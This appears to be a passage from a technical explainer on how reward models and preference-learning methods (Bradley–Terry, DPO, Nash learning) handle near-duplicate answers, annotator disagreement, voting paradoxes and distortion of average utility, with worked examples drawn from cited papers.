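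Pairwise training assumes part of IIA when a reward model uses one score for an answer in all its comparisons. The odds of choosing A over C must then equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, as they would if IIA also held for choices from larger sets. Near-duplicate answers alone don't violate this rule, but disagreement between people can. The fitted scores are then a compromise that depends on which pairs annotators compare most often. A developer who uses the scores to predict choices from larger sets assumes IIA in full.

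The KL penalty gives the trained policy its own softmax, but near-duplicates don't distort it because the reference policy already divides its probability among them. If the reference policy outputs "dog" half the time and "cat" and "feline" a quarter of the time each, giving all three the same score leaves those probabilities unchanged.

Some training methods lack this protection and fail even on pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and it uses an answer's log-probability as its score. If 60% of people prefer the popular kind, training makes each popular answer 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one. With ten answers of each kind, the policy produces the popular kind 60% of the time, as intended. With ten popular answers and a hundred unpopular ones, it produces the popular kind only 13% of the time (15/115). DPO avoids this because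 it divides each answer's probability by the reference policy's probability for that answer, which is already lower when there are many versions of the answer.

Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, which trains a model to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones by a set margin. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words to express has many more equivalent wordings than one that takes ten. They did not test this prediction on a language model.

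### Similar routes for a robot

Robotics researchers had already met this problem with trajectories, because trajectories form a continuum and almost every path has close neighbours. *LESS is More* gives the example of two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Adding two more routes on the right, very similar to the existing one, lowers the Boltzmann probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.25.

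The paper's alternative divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, including itself. For a finite set and β = 1, the rule is

P(i) = [exp(u_i) / Σ_k s(i, k)] / Σ_j [exp(u_j) / Σ_k s(j, k)],

where s(i, k) is 1 for options with identical features and falls toward 0 as their features move apart. If the three routes on the right count as identical, each has a total similarity of 3 and a weight of 1/3. The left route has a weight of 1, so its probability returns to 0.5. If the similarity between routes on the right is only 0.5, each has a total of 2 and a weight of 1/2, and the probability of going left is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

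In a test of the rule, people recruited online chose routes across a small grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw one good route on the left and three on the right, and 41% went left. That result differs significantly from the Boltzmann model's prediction of 23%, but not from the 47.5% that the similarity rule predicts if the routes on the right are treated as identical. But the second group had only 37 people, so the sampling error is about eight percentage points. A similarity of 0.65 would fit the 41% exactly, and the study is too small to distinguish that from full similarity.

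Similarity also affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. The Boltzmann model gives a demonstrated path a low probability when there are many similar paths, even under the right reward function. The robot therefore learns too little from that demonstration, and too much from one with few similar paths.

The correction did not always make the inferences more consistent. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the robot inferred their preferences by comparing each demonstration with a random sample of possible paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the similarity rule's results varied less between samples than the Boltzmann model's for single demonstrations and samples of up to 100 paths. When the robot combined all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. These results don't show which model was more accurate, because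 nobody knew the participants' true reward functions.

### Options the person never had

A robot watching someone has to guess what else they could have done, as with the push to the coffee-carrying arm, and it may guess wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

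A house-cleaning example shows how much the assumed options matter. Suppose a robot sees someone sweep the floor. If the person cares about cleanliness, leaving the floor dirty is worth 0, sweeping 1, vacuuming 2 and mopping 3. If they care only about saving effort, the same options are worth 0, −1, −2 and −3. The vacuum cleaner is broken and a neighbour has borrowed the mop, so the person could only sweep or leave the floor dirty. The robot initially considers the two motives equally likely and assumes β = 1.

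| Options the robot assumes | Probability of sweeping if they care about cleanliness | Probability of sweeping if they care about effort | Robot's belief that they care about cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, sweep | 0.73 | 0.27 | 73% |
| Do nothing, sweep, vacuum, mop | 0.09 | 0.24 | 27% |
| Sweep, vacuum, mop | 0.09 | 0.67 | 12% |

If the robot assumes the right options, sweeping is evidence that the person wants a clean floor. If it wrongly adds vacuuming and mopping, sweeping looks half-hearted. If it also leaves out the option of doing nothing, sweeping looks like the least cleaning the person could have done, and the robot becomes fairly confident that they don't want a clean floor.

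Freedman and colleagues measured such errors in simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to them, and the robot interpreted it using the wrong option set. The table shows the average reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. In the table, "the best option" means the best one in either set.

| Error in the assumed options | Could the person choose the best option? | Average loss |
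|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options included | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options included | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.059 |

The errors did little harm on average when the person could choose the best option. Freedman and colleagues proved that losses and gains cancel exactly if the person would make the same choice from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. The large loss in the last row arises because the robot may leave out every option worse than the person's choice, as in the last row of the cleaning example. But the median loss was zero for every type of error, and a single trial with a loss of 24.7 accounts for about half of the 2.059 average. So the experiment shows that rare failures can be severe, but it measures the average loss only roughly.

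Another simulation used a more realistic mistake, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal. The best route avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so the person's demonstration crossed some lava. The robot assumed they had rejected the better route, and it lost 0.666 in reward as a result.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large option set, since this makes the worst type of error less likely. For assistive robots, *I Know What You Meant* (2021) instead builds smaller option sets from the demonstrations users give. It criticises the assumption that every user can give any demonstration, because people with physical disabilities often can't show the robot what they want. A large set is fairly safe if the person could have chosen the best option, but a smaller one is better if they couldn't, because a large set can make physical limits look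 like preferences.

Comparisons largely avoid this guesswork because the developer knows which two answers the annotator saw, but feedback from everyday use often requires it. For example, Xu and colleagues mention customer-service workers who can pick one of several suggested replies or write their own. A worker who writes their own has chosen from everything they could have written, and the developer has no list of those options.

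### Protecting rewards from copied answers

Near-duplicate answers can change the scores even when annotators see only pairs, if the annotators disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) give an example with three answers in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. Forty percent of annotators rank them A, B, C, 30% rank them C, A, B, and 30% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the higher of two neighbours in their ranking.

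Across all annotators, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and A beats C 45% of the time. No single set of scores fits all three rates, because the odds multiply in the Boltzmann model and the first two rates would require A to beat C 76% of the time. When annotators compare all pairs equally often and each answer has its own score, the best-fitting scores rank answers by average win rate. This happens because fitting matches each answer's predicted wins to its observed wins, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores, and a higher score always predicts more wins.

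If each answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie, A wins 53% of the time on average, B 50% and C 47%. Adding an exact copy of C lowers A's average to 51% and raises B's to 53.5%, so B becomes the top answer although nobody's preferences have changed. This happens because B does well against C and A does not, and the copy makes comparisons with C count twice.

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues give each answer y a weight w(y), equal to the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies share a region of that space, so they also share its weight. The training loss becomes

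L = −Σ w(y) w(y′) p(y over y′) ln σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where p(y over y′) is the observed share of annotators who prefer y to y′, the first sum runs over all ordered pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty that keeps scores finite. If A, B and C each start with a weight of 1/3, the two copies of C get 1/6 each and A is the top answer again.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that under this loss, adding a near-copy of an answer changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original. The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly and that the data give the true share of people who prefer each answer in every pair.

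They also tried the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which played three types of annotator with different interests in food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions about romance had the highest average score, but after near-copies were added, descriptions about art did. With the weighted loss, adding near-copies hardly changed the averages. The researchers caution that real answers to such a prompt may not fall into groups this distinct, and that the test does not show how often copies cause trouble in practice.

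The protection has limitations. Real datasets often use each answer in only one comparison, far fewer than the proof requires. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first, but then the result depends on the grouping. The weights also give a lot of influence to an answer with no close neighbours, so one careless label on an unusual answer can matter more than many labels on common ones.

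The method also needs a measure of similarity. Procaccia and colleagues used the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only by the word "not" might have similar embeddings, although people would value them very differently. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, distance measure and space of possible answers. Developers no longer have to find every duplicate, but they must decide when two answers count as similar, much as users of the nested logit must decide which options belong in the same nest.

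## From 2023: Many annotators, one reward

When scores are fitted to pairwise comparisons, near-duplicate answers distort them only if annotators disagree. But disagreement can distort the scores without duplicates, even when there are only two answers.

Suppose 70% of annotators value answer A 2 units above answer B, and the other 30% value B 6 units above A. Everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. People in the larger group choose A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and people in the smaller group choose it with probability σ(−6) = 0.002. Answer A wins 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.002 = 61.7% of comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons scores A above B by ln(0.617/0.383) = 0.48. But the average utility of A minus that of B is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, which favours B.

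The two disagree because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A gap of 2 moves someone's choice probability 0.38 away from 0.5, and a gap of 6 moves it 0.50 away. The smaller group's preference is three times as strong, but it has only 1.3 times the effect on each person's choices. Noisier annotators would have given a better answer, because with β below about 0.35 the curve would be nearly straight over these gaps and B would win most comparisons.

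More data of this kind would not reveal the mistake, because a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.48 also produces a win rate of 61.7%, and in that population A is better on average. Halpern and colleagues point out that one can always construct such pairs of populations unless the link function is a straight line. A mixed logit allows for differences in taste, but standard RLHF fits one reward to everybody.

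### Ranking by Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and, when developers combine data from several labelling projects, the instruction the annotator received.

They proved that with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. With N answers, the Borda count of answer a is

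BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b p(a over b),

where p(a over b) is the share of all choices that favour a over b, and a's comparison with itself counts as a half. It is the average win rate that decided the winner in the earlier example of copied answers, where fitting matched each answer's predicted wins to its observed wins:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a over b).

The right-hand side is N times the Borda count, and the left-hand side rises with r(a), so a higher Borda count means a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo, who assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was correct, but the ranking result does not need that assumption.

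This result requires every answer to have its own freely adjustable score and all pairs to be equally common in the data. Real reward models share parameters between answers, which can make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that, when rewards are linear in known features, the fitted reward can score one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first.

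Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If they make up 80% of users and everyone chooses what suits them, other content wins 80% of comparisons, and the Boltzmann model scores it ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher. The gap is the same whether low-income students who don't see the grant information lose a minor convenience or the chance to go to college.

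If annotators could report their utilities as numbers, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the average utility. But everyone would have to use the same scale, which is one reason developers ask for comparisons instead.

### A third colour changes the winner

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers are in the data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so a reward model fitted to this pair scores blue higher. When green is added, the first two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Over all pairs, red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score.

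Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, but fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons puts red 0.31 above blue. That implies 58% of people prefer red, when only 40% do. Red gains because all five people prefer it to green, while only three prefer blue to green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that their experiments with language models support the analysis. The trained policy also switches to red only if the KL penalty is too weak to matter.

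Voting theorists call the condition that fails here independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the group's choice between two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Luce's condition has the same name but concerns the odds with which people choose. It holds for red and blue in this example, because two people pick red as their favourite colour and three pick blue, whether or not green is an option. The opposite happens with the pony and the two bicycles. Adding the second bicycle changes people's odds of choosing the pony over the first bicycle, which violates Luce's condition, but a reward model fitted to pairs scores all three equally before and after.

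Building Luce's condition into a model therefore doesn't prevent violations of the voting condition, because the voting condition concerns how the scores themselves change when developers add comparisons with another option.

Because a third option can change the result, annotators can also gain by lying. Suppose the two red-lovers really rank the colours red, blue, green. If they answer honestly, blue wins 8 comparisons and red wins 7. If they claim to prefer green to blue, red wins, as it did earlier. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could influence a reward model in this way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's preferences decide the outcome.

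Some developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority label before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then rank answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote, which would put blue first. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority.

### When the majority goes round in a circle

Majority preferences can form a cycle instead of a ranking, even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose the three rankings from the example of copied answers are equally common, so a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, a third C, A, B, and a third B, C, A. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

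Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these win rates to show that a single reward cannot represent the cycle. A win rate of 2/3 requires a score gap of ln 2, so the three gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would have to add up to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08. But they always add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts each pair separately.

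Whether a reward model runs into the cycle depends on what it can distinguish. Reward models usually compute a score from an embedding φ of the prompt and answer. Let p be the pooled win rate for a pair, and let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same under the embedding. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average of KL(p_φ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′))).

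The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different answers as the same. The second, the agreement cost, comes from forcing the remaining win rates onto one scale.

Suppose the embedding represents A and C identically. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so p_φ is a half. Equal scores match p_φ exactly, so the whole excess of 0.057 is embedding loss. If the embedding represents all three answers differently, the excess is still 0.057, but all of it is agreement cost. Dong and colleagues prove that as embeddings become more detailed, the embedding loss cannot rise and a lower bound on the agreement cost cannot fall. They also extend the decomposition to DPO.

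They tested this on three public datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot conversations). They turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences. On all three, adding dimensions to the embedding lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, which they take as evidence that a richer embedding can make a reward model worse.

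That conclusion is too strong for a fully fitted reward. If a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, it can reproduce any scores based on the coarser one, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. Increases in these tests may come from the fitting procedure, since the researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent and kept the DPO policy fixed during the evaluation. The decomposition is still useful for diagnosis because it separates errors that a better embedding could remove from errors that no single reward could remove.

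### Policies without a single score

One way to handle a cycle is to choose a probability distribution over answers instead of a single best answer. The majority margin between two answers is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A maximal lottery is a distribution whose average margin against every other distribution is at least zero. At least one always exists, because it is an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game where each player picks an answer and the margin is the payoff. In the cycle of A, B and C, the maximal lottery gives each answer a third of the time. In the colour example, it always gives blue, which beats each of the others by three votes to two.

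Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward such an equilibrium. Developers first fit a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer, without scoring each answer separately. The policy then trains against opponents based on its own earlier versions, usually with a KL penalty on both the policy and its opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this procedure approximates maximal lotteries. In their experiments, it followed majority preferences more reliably than standard RLHF did and was less affected by irrelevant options.

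In the case of the 70% and the 30%, an unpenalised Nash policy still always gives A, because A wins 61.7% of comparisons, even though B has the higher average utility. Near-duplicates can also still cause problems. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies do not affect a maximal lottery, but approximate ones can, however close they are to the original.

### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far these methods can fall short. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method learns from unlimited comparisons. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all populations,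 so a distortion of 1 would be perfect. Any limit on the learned policy's KL divergence from the reference policy also applies to the best policy.

The table gives their bounds for large β.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Lower bound for any method, with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

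The exact worst-case ratio, which β/2 approximates, is (β/2)(1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)). If people choose an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the time, β is 4.6 and the ratio is 2.34, so Nash learning always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. Typical losses may be much smaller. In the opening example, dividing all utilities by 6 puts them on the required scale with β = 6. Always giving A then achieves an average of 0.233 and always giving B achieves 0.3, a ratio of 1.29, compared with a worst case of 3.0 for that β.

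The loss comes from the curvature of σ. The curve is steepest for small gaps in utility, where the choice probability rises at a rate of β/4 per unit. Over the range from 0 to 1, the average rate is only σ(β) − 1/2. Dividing the first rate by the second gives exactly the figure above. If the curve were straight, the ratio would be 1 and the win rates would reveal average utilities.

Gölz and colleagues' lower bound uses a population in which a few people care a lot and everyone else cares slightly. With β = 4.6, suppose 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. People then split evenly on every pair of answers, so no method can identify the special one. Its average utility is 0.023, while each of the others averages 0.0098. With many answers to choose from, a method will almost always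 pick one of the others, whose average utility is lower by a factor of 2.34. This counts as a serious failure because distortion is a ratio, but the absolute loss is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof that Nash learning does no worse than this is short. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the shape of the curve guarantees that

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)u − (σ(β) − 1/2)v.

A Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. If u is the utility of the Nash policy's answer and v is the utility of the best policy's answer, the left-hand side of the inequality is at least zero when averaged over people and answers. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most (β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2) times the Nash policy's.

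### Why RLHF can do worse

The exponential result for RLHF comes from comparisons that concentrate on the wrong answers. In an example with three answers and β again equal to 4.6, 95% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. The other 5% value B at 1, and A and C at 0. A's average value is about four times B's, and 70% of people would choose A over B.

Now suppose C appears in the training comparisons 99 times as often as A or B. The reward model then learns about A and B almost entirely from their comparisons with C. A wins 5.1% of these and B wins 5.9%, so B gets the higher score. This matters when the policy can't switch to C, the best answer by far, because the reference policy almost never writes C and the KL limit is too tight to change that. The policy can then only move between A and B, and it moves to B, whereas a Nash policy uses the direct comparison and moves to A. As β grows,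 the losses in examples of this kind grow exponentially.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy generates. B now stands for an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities. In a representative case, they show that the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. When there is no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

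The two results are compatible, because Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch and explicitly left open what happens without one. Both papers assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, and Oko and colleagues' version of RLHF also clips the rewards, which limits the influence of extreme scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down merely because users are diverse. This is more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons on samples from the model they will train than for those who reuse a public dataset of other models' responses. The reassurance is also limited when people choose consistently, because β is then large and a distortion of order β can be large too.

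RLHF's distortion also depends on how developers pair the answers. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. They are concerned about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its users also bring different tasks, so the top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average.

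### Learning more about each person

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer. They tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The method identified where the two aims conflicted, even though the data didn't show which group each label came from. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to answer harmful requests, exploit this conflict. Penalising answers with a wide range of scores made the preference model much less likely to favour jailbroken responses. That penalty makes sense for harmful requests, but on matters of taste it would favour bland answers.

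The method shows that people disagree without showing how strongly each side feels. For that, developers need several choices from the same person. In the opening example, suppose each annotator judges A and B twice, with fresh noise each time. If everyone prefers A by 0.48, the two answers will match 53% of the time. If the population is the mixture of 70% and 30%, they will match 85% of the time. The pooled win rate is 61.7% in both cases, but the second question tells them apart. (Annotators who remember their first answer would spoil the test, so in practice developers would ask about different but related pairs.)

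Halpern and colleagues survey results that generalise this. When utility is linear in known features, and under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences. Asking each person to pick the best of three answers can also be enough. The time someone takes to decide may indicate how strongly they feel. A developer who knows the full distribution could maximise average utility or choose a different goal, such as protecting the people who would be worst off.

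But the training method has to use this information. Gölz and colleagues proved that even with several comparisons per person, their lower bound applies to any method that avoids answers that lose every majority contest, as RLHF and Nash learning both do. In a slightly altered version of their population, the special answer has the highest average utility but loses to every other answer by a narrow majority, so a method would have to overrule the majority on each of those pairs to find it.

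Even repeated choices reveal only the utility gap multiplied by β. The 30% who seem to prefer B by 6 might prefer it by only 2 but have a β three times as large. Average utility would then be 0.8 higher for A than for B. Gölz and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming everyone has the same β.

Giving different people different answers reduces the need to weigh one person's utility against another's. If the chatbot in the opening example knew which group each user belonged to, it could give everyone their preferred answer. Fitting a separate reward model for each person would take too many comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that instead treat each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared components and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices. Other methods fit one reward model per cluster of annotators. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can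 reinforce people's existing views.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that groups can help even with one comparison per person. The method uses characteristics the system can observe, such as a user's settings, to place each user in one or more groups. It keeps a distribution over answers for each group, blends the distributions for a user's groups, and updates them after each comparison. This avoids training a separate policy for every combination of groups, which could require up to 2^K policies for K groups because groups may overlap. The method aims to learn a policy that no fixed policy would beat by much within any group.

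With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, a distortion of about β/2 for large β. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The guarantee requires about ten times as many users in total for a group that makes up 1% of them as for one that makes up 10%.

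Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other ratings to measure the results. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of the average utility of its best single policy instead of 78%. The gain depends on choosing groups that help predict people's tastes. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the general worst case if the observable characteristics are unrelated to what people want.
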